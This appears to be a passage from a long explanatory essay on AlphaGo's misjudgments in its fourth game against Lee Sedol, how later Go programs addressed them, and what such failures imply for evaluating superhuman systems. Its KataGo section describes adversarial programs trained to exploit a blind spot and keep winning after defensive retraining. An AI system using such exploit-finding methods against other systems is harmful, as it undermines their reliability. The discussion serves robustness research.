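A delusion is fairly easy to recognise after a game, because the program's estimate stayed high and it then lost. It is much harder to recognise during a game, when the team could not reliably tell a misjudgment from a good judgment they did not understand. Silver recalled that in game five the whole team was convinced AlphaGo had another delusion, and realised only in the last few moves that its estimate had been right.

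### Why DeepMind expected self-play to remove them

Silver traced the errors to the human games, the search and the learning algorithm. The team tried many remedies, and he was tempted to add more Go knowledge by hand. He came to believe that the only workable remedy in a complex system was to let the program correct its own errors.

If the program overrates a certain kind of position, it will steer toward such positions in its training games. If it then loses, training lowers its estimate for them, and the next version avoids them or learns to play them better. But this correction depends on the other side finding the refutation. If both sides neglect moves like M10 and K12, the overrated position keeps winning in training and its estimate stays too high.

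The tree search helps to find those refutations. Thomas Anthony, a researcher who had developed a very similar training method, explained how in the Reddit session. The program trains against a copy of itself. When it starts to target a weakness in that copy, the search also examines the defences and can find a better one before the network learns to rely on the weakness. Anthony also argued that an opponent who leaves familiar positions will usually have to play some moves that the search can answer strongly, and so will fall behind. Lee's wedge had been an exception for the 2016 program.

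Silver gave ladders as an example of a weakness that training did fix. In a ladder, one player chases a chain across the board with repeated ataris, and if the chain cannot escape, every stone added to it increases the loss. Early in its training, AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without human games, sometimes played out ladders across the whole board, even when it was sophisticated in other ways. The fully trained program read every meaningful ladder correctly in the games the team analysed.

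Lex Fridman asked Silver whether correcting some errors creates others. Silver said that it does, but that theory still gave him reason for confidence. If a program could store every position of a two-player game in a table, repeated self-improvement would lead to perfect play. That guarantee does not extend to a network playing Go, which has about 10<sup>170</sup> positions. The network has to generalise from a tiny fraction of them, so correcting its play in one kind of position can make it worse in another.

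He also made the testable prediction that, with more computing power, the same algorithm would produce a program that beat its predecessor 100–0, and that a later run would beat that program by the same score. Such a match is a good test of growing strength but a poor test for delusions, because a program could win every game and still have a weakness that its predecessor never exposes.

*Playing With, and Against, Computers*, another interview with Silver, in Communications of the ACM, provides more direct evidence. DeepMind had collected 100 positions in which AlphaGo was delusional. AlphaZero, a later program that learned Go, chess and shogi by the same general method, judged all 100 correctly by the end of its training. When the team retrained AlphaZero from new random weights, training fixed the same delusions in roughly the same order.

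Success on one hundred positions is much better evidence of a repair than success on one, but these were AlphaGo's known delusions, and AlphaZero may have had others. The repeated order of learning across runs also suggests that success was not luck in a particular run. But if separate runs learn things in the same order, they may also share gaps in what they learn last, and comparing two runs would not reveal those gaps.

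### The "anti-AlphaGo"

DeepMind may also have built an opponent to find gaps in AlphaGo's knowledge. Uberdude, who attended a talk by Hassabis in Cambridge in March 2017, wrote in the forum report *Exploring the Frontiers of Knowledge* that Hassabis described an "anti-AlphaGo" the team developed after the Lee match. It was designed to choose moves that AlphaGo did not explore, both to fill those gaps and to keep AlphaGo from adapting too closely to its own style of play.

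An opponent that plays neglected moves on purpose would supply training positions like those the value network may have lacked in game four. Uberdude added that AlphaGo no longer made the mistake that had followed move 78, but he did not know whether the anti-AlphaGo was the reason.

In October, Silver told a reader that DeepMind "never guided AlphaGo to address specific weaknesses" and never used human nudges. The two accounts are compatible if the anti-AlphaGo chose neglected moves automatically, without anyone directing it to a particular fault. Another reader asked whether DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero against such an opponent, and got no answer. Silver said in the same session that self-play is already somewhat adversarial, because each version looks for an "anti-strategy" against the previous one. Nobody has published how the anti-AlphaGo chose its moves or how much it contributed.

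### What changed in Master and Zero

The next public version was AlphaGo Master, which played online around New Year 2017 and against Ke Jie in May. AlphaGo Zero followed in October. Silver had thought of its algorithm on his honeymoon, before the Seoul match, but the team was too busy preparing for the match to try it. The main aim was to find a method that would work outside Go, and he gave it only about an even chance of matching the earlier programs.

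#### Priors from the search

The 2016 policy network learned to predict strong amateurs. Zero's network learns to predict the search. Silver and colleagues train it after each round of self-play to reduce

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

together with a small penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the network's estimate of that result, $p(a)$ is the prior it gives to move $a$, and $\pi(a)$ is the share of the search's visits that went to the move. If a move had a prior of 1% but the search gave it 15% of the visits, training pulls the prior toward 15%. The next search starts with that knowledge and can spend its visits looking further ahead.

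This addresses both the policy network's neglect of key moves and the problem Huang suggested, that the answer was "too deep in the tree". In the earlier example of an eight-move line, only one visit in 160,000 reached the end. If training raises the share of visits going to each of White's correct moves from 10% to 50%, the same as Black's, one visit in 256 reaches the end.

The method could also make neglect permanent, since a move the search never tries gets a target of zero. Zero's training games therefore mix random noise into the priors for the position on the board:

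$$P(a) = 0.75\,p(a) + 0.25\,\eta(a)$$

The noise $\eta$ sums to 1 over all legal moves and has a weight of 0.25. With 280 legal moves, it adds about 0.0009 to each move's prior on average, nine times the prior of Lee's wedge, but most of it falls on a few randomly chosen moves. The search can still reject a move after trying it. The noise applies only at the root of the search tree, so it helps the program try unusual moves in training without making it consider them at every position.

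Zero also adds a position to the tree and assigns priors to the next moves on the first visit, rather than after about 40 visits as the 2016 program did.

#### One network instead of two

Zero has a single network that produces both the priors and the value. When Silver and colleagues compared the two designs, the shared network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting the winner, and it made the program about 600 Elo points stronger. Sharing is relevant to the value network's weakness because both tasks can use the same information. To predict a move like K12, a network has to detect that the stone at K11 is short of liberties, and a shared network can also use this to evaluate whether the centre is safe.

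Sharing also has a drawback. If the network misjudges a group of stones, its priors may steer the search away from the refutation while its value estimate gives no sign that one is needed. The 2016 program could also make both errors, but its two networks at least learned separately.

Okun, reporting from Silver's talk at the Ke Jie match, wrote that the Seoul version examined about 100,000 moves a second. Master used a tenth of the computation and ran on a single machine. Schrittwieser attributed the reduction mainly to the shared network and its better training. Master was stronger despite using much less computation, so DeepMind's improvement evidently did not come from searching longer.

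#### No rollouts

AlphaGo Zero evaluates a leaf position with its network alone, without rollouts. This has little to do with the failure to predict move 78, but it addresses Kierulf's explanation of the collapse, which was that careless replies in the rollouts made empty threats look good. Without rollouts, an empty threat can look good only because of the replies the search tries or an error in the network's evaluation. But removing rollouts also removed a partly independent check on the network's mistakes.

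Master had the shared network and priors learned from the search, but it kept rollouts and hand-designed input features. Okun reported that DeepMind trained Master entirely on its predecessors' self-play games, but according to the 2017 paper, training began with human games. These accounts may refer to different stages of training. Either way, Master still used rollouts, so its results cannot show what removing them achieved.

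Other evidence suggests that removing them did not end the odd threats. Readers in the Reddit session complained that both Master and Zero played needless forcing moves, which Michael Redmond had often criticised. One reader suggested that AlphaGo played these moves to gain thinking time. Silver replied only that the program used a simple rule to manage its time, tuned to win more self-play games, and that a more sophisticated rule might help a little.

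### The records and what they can show

Around New Year 2017, Master won all 60 of the unofficial online games it played at fast time limits against leading professionals (Morris, 2017, *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs*). In May it beat Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, winning the first game by half a point. After three days of training, Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. Each side had two hours, as in Seoul, and Zero used four tensor processing units while its opponent used 48.

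A perfect record does not mean a failure rate of zero. If a program fails in a fraction $p$ of games, the chance of $n$ games without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves this chance at 5% is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The approximation is good for large $n$ but useless for three games, where it gives 100%.

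| Record | Games lost | Exact 95% upper bound on the loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Master against professionals online | 0 of 60 | 4.9% |
| Master against Ke Jie | 0 of 3 | 63% |
| Zero against the Seoul version | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |

The online games show a real improvement. If Master had still lost one game in five to delusions, its chance of winning 60 in a row would have been about 1.5 in a million. But a loss rate of one in 50 would also fit the record well. Master would have needed about 3,000 games without a loss to bring the upper bound on that rate down to one in 1,000.

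These are bounds on losses, and a program can win despite a delusion, for example when it is far ahead or its opponent has only 30 seconds to find a refutation. If opponents punished only half of Master's delusions, the bound on delusions from the online games would be about 10% instead of 5%.

The rule also assumes that the games are independent. Master's 60 games came from one program over a few days, and if the same few openings recurred, the games tested fewer different situations than 60 unrelated games would have. The 100 games between Zero and the Seoul version all had the same two players.

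The assumption that the games are typical is even more doubtful. The bound applies only to games like those in the record, so it doesn't cover an opponent who is looking for a weakness. Such an opponent may lose a hundred games, find a weakness, and then win every game after that. Wang and Gleave (2023) later beat KataGo with programs trained to exploit it, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

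Silver warned that self-play makes AlphaGo "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself", so AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 record against the Seoul version is especially weak evidence about delusions. DeepMind had found that Master could give the Seoul version a three-stone handicap, meaning three extra stones on the board at the start, but Silver would not translate this into a handicap against humans.

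Hassabis was careful about the same point in May 2017, when he told reporters after the first game against Ke Jie that "we believe we have fixed that knowledge gap", according to a listener's transcript of the press conference. He added that there could be many other gaps that neither AlphaGo nor DeepMind knew about, and that the team had come to see whether Ke could expose them. Silver similarly called Master considerably stronger "at least in self-play". Five months later, Silver made the bolder claim that DeepMind had finally erased the delusions, though he said in the same session that there would always be weaknesses because perfect play is out of reach.

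The winning records are even weaker evidence of whether DeepMind had fixed the collapse, because it began only after AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning fell, and a program that wins all its games rarely plays from behind. Master and Zero still maximised the chance of winning and ignored the margin, so the differences in estimated chance between moves could still become very small in a lost position.

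DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, so it did publish games that AlphaGo lost. Redmond reviewed many of them, and a reader told Silver that the reviews had found moves no professional would play. Silver answered that such moves are bad only for someone trying to maximise the score, and asked whether a lower-scoring move is bad if it leads to a sure win. His answer is a good defence of the winning side's moves, but it does not apply to the losing side's.

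## Later Go programs, 2019 to 2026: did the failure come back?

In game four, AlphaGo rated its chances highly, missed a tactic, took several moves to detect the problem and then played badly. Later programs have failed in some of these ways, but none of the best-known cases clearly combines all four. The first comparable case came in December 2019, when Lee Sedol beat a Korean program and commentators again singled out his move 78.

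### Lee Sedol against HanDol, December 2019

Lee announced his retirement in November 2019, saying that there was now "an entity that cannot be defeated". He then played a three-game farewell match against HanDol, a program from the South Korean games company NHN. HanDol had beaten five leading professionals by January 2019. Aju News reported that the fifth was the 18-year-old Shin Jin-seo, who thought players of his generation would find it hard to win even if they worked at it.

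In the first game, on 18 December, Lee played Black with a two-stone handicap, and HanDol received 7.5 points of komi. White moves first in a handicap game, so Lee's moves were even-numbered, as in game four. HanDol resigned after move 92. Kim (2019) wrote in *Lee Se-dol beats Korean-made AI in 1st round* that the game had the same format as the 2016 match, and did not mention the two stones.

By the middle of the game Lee had plenty of territory, but HanDol had surrounded a large black group on the right side, and Lee would have lost his lead if it had died. HanDol estimated its own chance of winning at about 10% early on and almost 30% shortly before move 78, according to a round-up of Korean coverage by Yeo Dong-eun (여동은, 2019). That left Lee the favourite at about 70%, roughly the same chance that AlphaGo's value network had given AlphaGo before it lost.

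With move 78, Lee attacked three of the white stones surrounding his group. HanDol answered wrongly, and a few moves later Lee had caught all three in a net, a loose enclosure that the stones cannot escape. The capture made his group safe and practically decided the game.

Most commentators called move 78 decisive. Kim Mansu, an 8 dan professional commentating at the venue, picked move 82, and Han Seungju, a 6 dan, credited both. Lee was puzzled. He said nobody could have predicted his move 78 against AlphaGo, but this move 78 was obvious and any professional would have played it.

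Lee Chang-yul, who led HanDol's development, said the program had not predicted move 78 at all, and that the similarity to the AlphaGo game gave him goosebumps. His remark addresses only the failure to predict the move. HanDol's wrong reply needs a separate explanation, as AlphaGo's did in game four.

Song Taegon, who had also commentated on game four, thought HanDol had misread a ladder. In the forum discussion *Lee Sedol v HanDol*, Uberdude suggested that the error might have arisen because some of the black stones forming the net could not be captured in a ladder. He still considered it a rather dumb way to lose, since Leela Zero found the net after a few thousand cycles of search. He later wrote, citing a professional's videos, that HanDol had run two million at move 78. If that figure is right, HanDol had enough computing time, and its network probably directed the search away from the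 net or misjudged the result, unless the software had a bug.

Another user in the discussion, Tryss, reported that KataGo also had a blind spot in the same fight, at Lee's move 82. But KataGo's analysis showed that Lee had lost very little of his initial advantage, so he may never have been in as much danger as the live commentary suggested.

The handicap may have contributed to HanDol's mistake. NHN had said that HanDol trained only on even games, although a television report in Yeo's round-up said it had two months of handicap training after three years of even games. On either account, handicap games made up little or none of its training. Yoo Changhyuk, a 9 dan professional, found HanDol steady in even games and shaky in handicap games. Unfamiliarity with handicap games could explain poor judgment of the whole board, but capturing stones in a net works the same way whether or not Black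 started with extra stones.

HanDol's tactical oversight resembles AlphaGo's, but HanDol was already behind by its own estimate when it happened. Its estimated chance of winning dropped steeply after the mistake and was at 4% or below after move 87. The coverage does not give the move at which the drop began, so it is hard to tell how late the program detected the problem. HanDol made only seven moves between Lee's move 78 and its resignation, too few for a collapse like AlphaGo's. The television report called those moves wild, but most belonged to the same lost fight.

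HanDol won the second game, played without a handicap. The third, with two stones again, is in some ways the better comparison. In the first corner fight, HanDol evaluated Lee's stones as dying and the game as won, but Lee had a clever move that saved them. So this time HanDol did have a high estimate based on a misjudged fight. It recovered, drawing level by about move 100 by Uberdude's account, and it was far ahead when Lee resigned. A program can evidently go on playing well after its evaluation corrects a serious mistake, at least when most of the board is still empty.

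Lee did not think HanDol was especially strong. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean AI 'Handol' VS Chinese AI 'Jueyi'*, he said afterwards that a good younger professional would have given HanDol a much harder match, and that it still lagged behind Jueyi, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. HanDol's mistakes are therefore weak evidence about the best programs of 2019.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

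Lee found the wedge during one ordinary game, whereas Wang, Gleave and their colleagues deliberately looked for a weakness in KataGo and found one they could exploit repeatedly. They trained an opposing program against it, over more than a million games according to The Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. The opponent leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, and it can win even when KataGo searches 10 million visits per move. The Asia Business Daily's *Human Imagination* reported that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned to do this by hand and won 14 of 15 games. He thought intermediate amateurs could learn it too. KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training, which seems to have made the attack harder without stopping it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version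 of the attack won 65% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and another won 56% against the May 2024 KataGo at 65,536 visits. KataGo's error resembles AlphaGo's in that both programs misjudged whether stones were safe. KataGo makes the error even when it searches for very long, which suggests that the network's evaluation is at fault. DeepMind published no comparable test of the position after move 78, and it is unknown whether Lee could have beaten the 2016 AlphaGo again with a similar wedge.

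### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

Ten years after the AlphaGo match, Shin Jin-seo, then 26 and the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. Analysis software gave him a lead of about 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning at the start of each game. Shin had chosen the handicap himself. He explained that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would have favoured him, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

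Shin had five hours for each game, followed by one overtime period of 30 seconds. KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, and Korea JoongAng Daily reported that it could examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

| Date | Result | Moves | Shin's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | Started at 99%, fell below even after about 100 moves |
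| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | Dipped to 89% during a fight in the centre |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | Stayed above 95% throughout |

Some press coverage was unclear about the handicap. *PC Gamer* left it out of the headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. International Business Times Australia also omitted it from the headline *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, but explained it later in the article. After the second game, Kyunghyang Shinmun's headline said that Shin had surpassed AI ten years after Lee Sedol, and only the text mentioned the handicap. After the third, the newspaper wrote that his two wins proved human free will could overcome the perfection of AI, a large claim given that he started those games 18.5 points ahead. Son's headline on the game Shin lost mentioned the two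 stones.

#### Why the wins do not repeat game four

In game four, AlphaGo lost a lead it had built from an even start. In the two games Shin won, KataGo was behind throughout, so it had no lead to lose and no high estimate of its chances that could turn out to be wrong. Shin's wins show that the strongest human can sometimes hold on to a two-stone advantage, which helps measure the gap in strength but reveals no particular weakness in KataGo.

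Shin said that the result did not compare with Lee's single win. The Korea Times reported that he also could not say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones. Before the match, some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones.

#### The 99% in game one

In the game he lost on 17 July, Shin had a 99% chance of winning from the start because he had two extra stones. International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* says his winning probability "had briefly exceeded 99%" before he made a critical error. This wording suggests that he built up the lead during the game, which makes the loss look like a dramatic reversal.

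The 99% figure also overstated Shin's chances. Because KataGo learned from self-play, 99% is roughly what a player of its strength could expect with an 18.5-point lead. Shin was weaker than his opponent and could expect to lose points as the game went on. He had said he had never beaten a comparably strong program in practice, even with two stones. If 99% had been his true chance in each game, he would have had about a 3% chance of losing at least one of the three.

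KataGo unsettled Shin with its second move, an approach to his corner from three spaces away. Hong Minpyo, the national team coach, was commentating and said he had never seen such a move. Shin thought it lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of his preparation useless.

Shin kept the lead until the middle of the game, then made a mistake at move 90. He sensed that the game had become close and tried to surround KataGo's large central group at move 102, which was the losing move, according to Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용*. (Son gives it as Black's move 103, but Black's moves have even numbers in a handicap game.) The group escaped, and KataGo then captured five stones in the lower right corner. Shin resigned when he was 28.8 points behind.

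Here Shin lost a lead and then made things worse, as AlphaGo had in game four. But he noticed the danger quickly, and he lost by attempting an ambitious attack rather than by making empty threats.

#### How KataGo played from behind

The match is more informative about the collapse than about the wedge, because it shows a modern program playing two whole games from behind. Under the rules, a player could resign only if two-thirds of the time had passed and the player had either lost a large group or fallen at least 30 points behind.

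KataGo did not collapse. Of the 18.5 points Shin started with, it won back 14 in the second game and 7 in the third. In the second game, Shin secured a quarter of the board with an opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which left KataGo less room to complicate the game. Later he cut through KataGo's central stones, and its counterattack lowered his chance of winning to 89%. He admitted afterwards that he had briefly thought he might lose.

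Some of these gains came from Shin's own choices. Park Jungsang, who commentated on the third game, told Segye Ilbo that Shin had knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple. A player who is 18 points ahead can do that several times and still win. Still, KataGo was closing the gap in both games, whereas AlphaGo's bad moves had widened it.

After the match, Shin said AI's weakness seemed to be that it was "too perfect", and that "even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks". The Korean word he used for "desperate risks" means a do-or-die move that a professional plays when ordinary moves will lose.

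AlphaGo's poor moves in the collapse were too easy to answer to give it a real chance, though they might look like desperate risks. KataGo estimates the score, which gives it some protection against wasting points this way.

The same protection could explain Shin's complaint, since a program that tries to keep the score close will gamble less. Steady play brought KataGo within five points of him in the second game. It never came close to winning the third, where a human professional would probably have tried something reckless.

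## What has been argued from the game about superhuman systems

People began using AlphaGo's play to argue about superhuman machines in general before it had lost a game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, posted an essay while AlphaGo was winning game three, and the Future of Life Institute republished it three days later as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016). He argued that spectators who think they have spotted a mistake by AlphaGo should assume they are wrong, and compared them to people who look at the S&P 500 share index and think they can see a pattern worth trading on.

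Yudkowsky calls a system instrumentally efficient if its moves may be imperfect but a human cannot tell in which direction they fall short. Similarly, an investor may know that some shares are mispriced without knowing which ones to sell.

Then AlphaGo lost game four with moves that amateurs could see were bad. In a note added to the essay, Yudkowsky conceded that the loss had "at least partially invalidated" it. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few were "actually stupid". He used the name Kasparov Window, after the chess champion, for the stage when a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still find and exploit its flaws, and said the window might be wider than he had thought. He thought chess programs had left this stage years earlier. He had nothing general to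 say about such machines because their flaws depend so much on their inner workings, but he hoped that people would avoid building a general AI of this kind.

### Superhuman with bugs, or only a little stronger

A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, answered "Nonsense" and argued that AlphaGo was somewhat better than Lee but not a lot better. The commenter thought it very unlikely that there was a bug, in the sense of the algorithm failing to do what its designers intended. The commenter argued instead that Lee had played better that day and that AlphaGo's kind of algorithm does badly once it is losing.

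Two different kinds of program could have produced the same match score. One has an 80% chance of beating Lee in every game. The other wins every normal game but has a delusion in one game out of five and loses it. Both win 80% of their games, so both would be rated about 240 Elo points above him. Removing the delusions would make the second program almost unbeatable, while the first would have to get better at Go in general.

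Later events fit Yudkowsky's description better. Silver's account of occasional delusions in otherwise superhuman play is close to "superhuman with bugs", and Master won 60 straight games less than a year later. But DeepMind had strengthened the whole program by then, so Master's record doesn't show how much removing delusions helped.

The commenter was probably wrong about how Lee got ahead, since AlphaGo still had a winning reply after the wedge, but he had a point about the collapse. If Kierulf's explanation is right, the search was working as DeepMind had designed it to when it made those empty threats.

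MIT Technology Review's *Go Master Salvages a Victory* argued instead that Lee won by thinking about AlphaGo's design rather than the stones. The article compared AlphaGo's readiness to accept small losses to a Japanese style called *souba*, roughly "market price", and said Lee had realised he needed to upend the market. His all-or-nothing invasion fits that description, but the same strategy had failed before, and he played the wedge because he had no other move. He chose a kind of game in which an error by AlphaGo would do serious damage to its position, but that did not require him to know where AlphaGo would make one.

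DeepMind said little publicly about what the loss meant. Hassabis called it "very valuable" that day, according to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*. In its post after the match, Google named two lessons, neither about game four. The first was that similar technology might find solutions people overlook in other fields, and the second was that AlphaGo was really a human achievement.

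### An unlikely move and an unfamiliar position

Some people argue that AlphaGo's skill was brittle, meaning that it played superbly in positions like its training examples and failed in positions unlike them. The best support for this is Aja Huang's remark about "too few similar positions", from the notes in the discussion started by wineandgolover. People often also cite AlphaGo's prior of 1 in 10,000 for move 78. This figure has been exaggerated in some retellings. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on how fairly games compare humans with AI, gives a probability of about one in ten million for both move 37 and move 78.

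The prior is weaker evidence of an unfamiliar position than it seems, because an unlikely move can lead to a familiar one. A stone on a pointless spot at the edge of the board has a tiny prior, but the position after it is easy to judge because almost nothing has changed. Players can also reach a very strange position through moves that each looked reasonable at the time.

Moves that are individually unlikely can also be fairly common as a group. About 280 points were empty before the wedge. If the policy network gave each of them a prior just under 1 in 10,000, the priors would add up to about 2.8%, and an opponent who made 90 moves could play two or three such moves in a game. That is an upper limit, and the real number may be far smaller, but the chance of seeing some move with a prior that low can be higher than 1 in 10,000.

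"Unfamiliar" also has to mean more than "never seen before", because practically every middle-game position is new, and AlphaGo handled most of them very well. Even if each of the 77 moves before the wedge had a prior of 0.5, which is generous, the chance of that exact sequence would be about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup>. Unfamiliarity can explain the collapse only if the position combined features in a way that the value network had not learned to judge. Someone has to measure that independently of whether the network misjudged the position, or the explanation is circular.

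The position was not obviously unusual. Two strong players reached it by trying to win, and the first eleven moves repeated game two. DeepMind never released the training set, so outsiders can't count the similar positions in it. Leela Zero's choice of K10 suggests that the position may just be hard, but this doesn't refute Huang, because Leela Zero's self-play might have had the same gap.

A researcher could test this claim by taking a large number of games and sorting the positions by some measure of unfamiliarity, such as how much several separately trained networks disagree about them. If the estimates are no worse in the unfamiliar positions than in the familiar ones, that would be evidence against the explanation. Sorting the positions again by the prior of the opponent's last move would show whether surprise independently makes the estimates worse. DeepMind could have run both tests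 in 2016, and anyone with enough computing time can run them with KataGo.

KataGo's development gives some support to the idea that Go programs can misjudge unfamiliar positions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* lists unusual shapes and very large fights as weaknesses of modern Go programs. It describes an attempt to train KataGo on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a famously hard whole-board problem from an old Japanese collection. Some training games started from the problem itself, and more started from positions in earlier human solutions and in the program's own preferred lines. The developers weren't sure at first that a program could learn it. Such blind spots do exist, then, but that problem is much stranger than game four. There is good evidence that AlphaGo misjudged the position after the wedge, and it is a reasonable guess that it did so because the position was unfamiliar.

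### Average strength and the worst case

An Elo rating summarises results over many games, so it can hide a rare but disastrous weakness, as the example of the two programs shows. The usual reply is that more training removed this error. DeepMind's later programs avoided AlphaGo's known delusions, and according to AI Sensei, KataGo keeps its lead after move 78.

The errors discussed so far had already been found, and a clean record does not rule out others. Playing n games without a loss only limits the loss rate to about 3/n, and only against similar opponents. Opponents trained to exploit KataGo kept beating it even after its developer trained it against them. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), an article from the research group FAR AI, explains that self-play works so well because both players are always at the same level, so the program gets a steady supply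 of slightly harder opponents and never has to start against a world champion. But self-play is unlikely to produce an opponent that plays poorly overall and knows one trick, because that opponent is not at the program's level.

Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* argues that those attacks show superhuman strength can be fragile and raise the question of whether more general systems have similar vulnerabilities. The attacks are better evidence of fragility than game four because the researchers could repeat the failure and measure how often it occurred. But game four shows that a failure could be found without a million training games. Lee found one in an afternoon, in a program whose designers had been looking for such faults for months.

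Stronger programs generally make fewer bad mistakes, so it is too strong to claim that average strength indicates little about worst cases. But a rating sets no limit on how bad the remaining mistakes are, or on how easily an opponent can steer the game toward them.

### What a weaker observer could have noticed

The commentators in Seoul judged the games poorly. In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, a participant recalled that Michael Redmond thought Lee was winning during game one, said near the end that he didn't expect it to be close, and was visibly surprised when Lee resigned. If a 9 dan professional could be that wrong about who was ahead, his disagreement with AlphaGo was weak evidence that AlphaGo had erred.

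Lost points were also weak evidence, because AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory. Irpan (2016) reminded readers of this in a blog post during the match, after commentators found it strange that AlphaGo gave points away.

In game four, however, some weaker observers were right. Amateurs saw that moves 87, 97 and 101 were bad, and Kim Myungwan could not make the wedge work against the right reply. Unlike Redmond's objections in game one, theirs came with a short sequence of moves that anyone who knows the rules can check, such as White's block at Q8 after move 87. The stronger player's opinion deserves more weight when the objection rests on a feeling that White is ahead, which nobody can check.

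This is a useful exception to Yudkowsky's original advice, since a person can often verify a refutation he would never have found alone. It would have helped much less at move 79, because K10 had no one-move refutation and the case for L10 depended on quiet follow-ups such as G10. Someone could have proposed L10 and had AlphaGo search the resulting position for comparison, but the comparison would have been useless if the value network misjudged that position too.

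DeepMind's team could also see, as spectators could not, that Lee had just played a move with a very low prior and that the value network's output stayed around 70%. A program could treat that combination as a warning and spend ten minutes on its reply instead of one. The extra time needed would depend on how often unlikely moves occur, which might be several times a game, nearly always harmlessly. As yoyoma argued, longer thought might not have saved AlphaGo. Even with these figures, the team raised a false alarm in game five.

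### Checking an estimate against the program's own moves

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses a more systematic method that needs no expert, looking for pairs of answers that cannot both be right. One of its checks applies directly to game four. Suppose a program estimates Black's chance of winning at 70% and recommends a move. That estimate already assumes that Black plays well, so it should stay at about 70% after Black plays the recommended move, and again after White's expected reply. If it is then 20%, at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong, even if nobody can say which.

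They allow for small changes. They expect the shrinking uncertainty as a game goes on to shift a good estimate by something on the order of 1/N, where N is the number of moves left, counting both players' moves.

Fluri and colleagues ran the check on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that also combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. They used 400,000 positions from a database of chess games and let the program examine 400 positions before each estimate, which is enough for superhuman play. On a scale from −1 to +1, the estimate changed by more than 0.1 after the recommended move in 2.6% of the positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.03%, or about 120 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Black's estimated chance fell from 68% to 0% because the recommended move allowed White to checkmate. So even chess programs were still partly in the Kasparov Window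 in 2023, at least with a short search.

Eight times as much search made such failures between 3 and 6.6 times rarer. That supports the view that stronger programs make fewer bad errors, but more search eliminates them slowly. In a related check, the researchers rotated or mirrored boards without pawns, which should not change the program's estimate. They used a genetic algorithm to look for positions where the estimate did change, and found large discrepancies up to nine times more often than in random positions.

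In game four, AlphaGo chose K10 itself, and the value network's output fell from around 70% at move 79 to a much lower value at move 87. If Lee's four replies between those moves were the ones the search had expected, AlphaGo failed the check. DeepMind did not publish the expected replies, but they hardly matter if the estimate is supposed to describe the result of best play, as Fluri and colleagues assume for chess programs. Lee's best reply would then leave AlphaGo's true prospects unchanged, and any other reply would improve them. A drop after a surprising reply therefore means that the earlier estimate did not account for that reply.

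Getting the warning before move 79 is harder. AlphaGo could have followed its own expected line for eight moves after K10 and evaluated the resulting position, but this works only if the line includes the moves that cause the trouble. If the search neglected M10 or K12, it would have followed a more favorable continuation and again estimated a 70% chance of winning. A program's evaluations can be consistent with each other even when it has a blind spot. Fluri and colleagues make the same reservation about all their checks, noting that a program can pass them and still be wrong, although a failure does prove an error.

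### What one fall from 70% proves

A program's estimate can also be read as a probability of winning based on the limited analysis it has done so far, rather than as the result of best play. Such an estimate can fall without having been wrong, just as a dry day does not refute a 70% forecast of rain. It should be judged by whether it is calibrated, meaning that the program wins 70% of all games in which the estimate has just reached 70%, and 20% of those in which it has just reached 20%.

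Take a calibrated estimate that starts at 70%, and let $q$ be the chance that it falls to 20% or lower at some point. At least 80% of the games in which it does so must end in a loss. But the program loses only 30% of all the games, so

$$0.8\,q \le 0.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \le \frac{0.3}{0.8} = 37.5\%$$

A perfectly calibrated program could therefore have a fall like this in more than a third of the games where its win estimate reaches 70%. The rate is highest if, in every such game, the estimate either touches exactly 20% at some point or the program wins without that happening. This limit doesn't depend on the speed of the fall, so the sudden drop at move 87 is no stronger evidence of poor calibration than a slow one would be.

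If a program's win estimates are calibrated, the chance that its estimate falls from $p$ to $a$ is at most $(1-p)/(1-a)$. The limit is 12.5% for a fall from 90% to 20%, and 1.25% for a fall from 99% to 20%. If Hassabis had reported 99% at move 79, this one game would have been fairly strong evidence against the value network.

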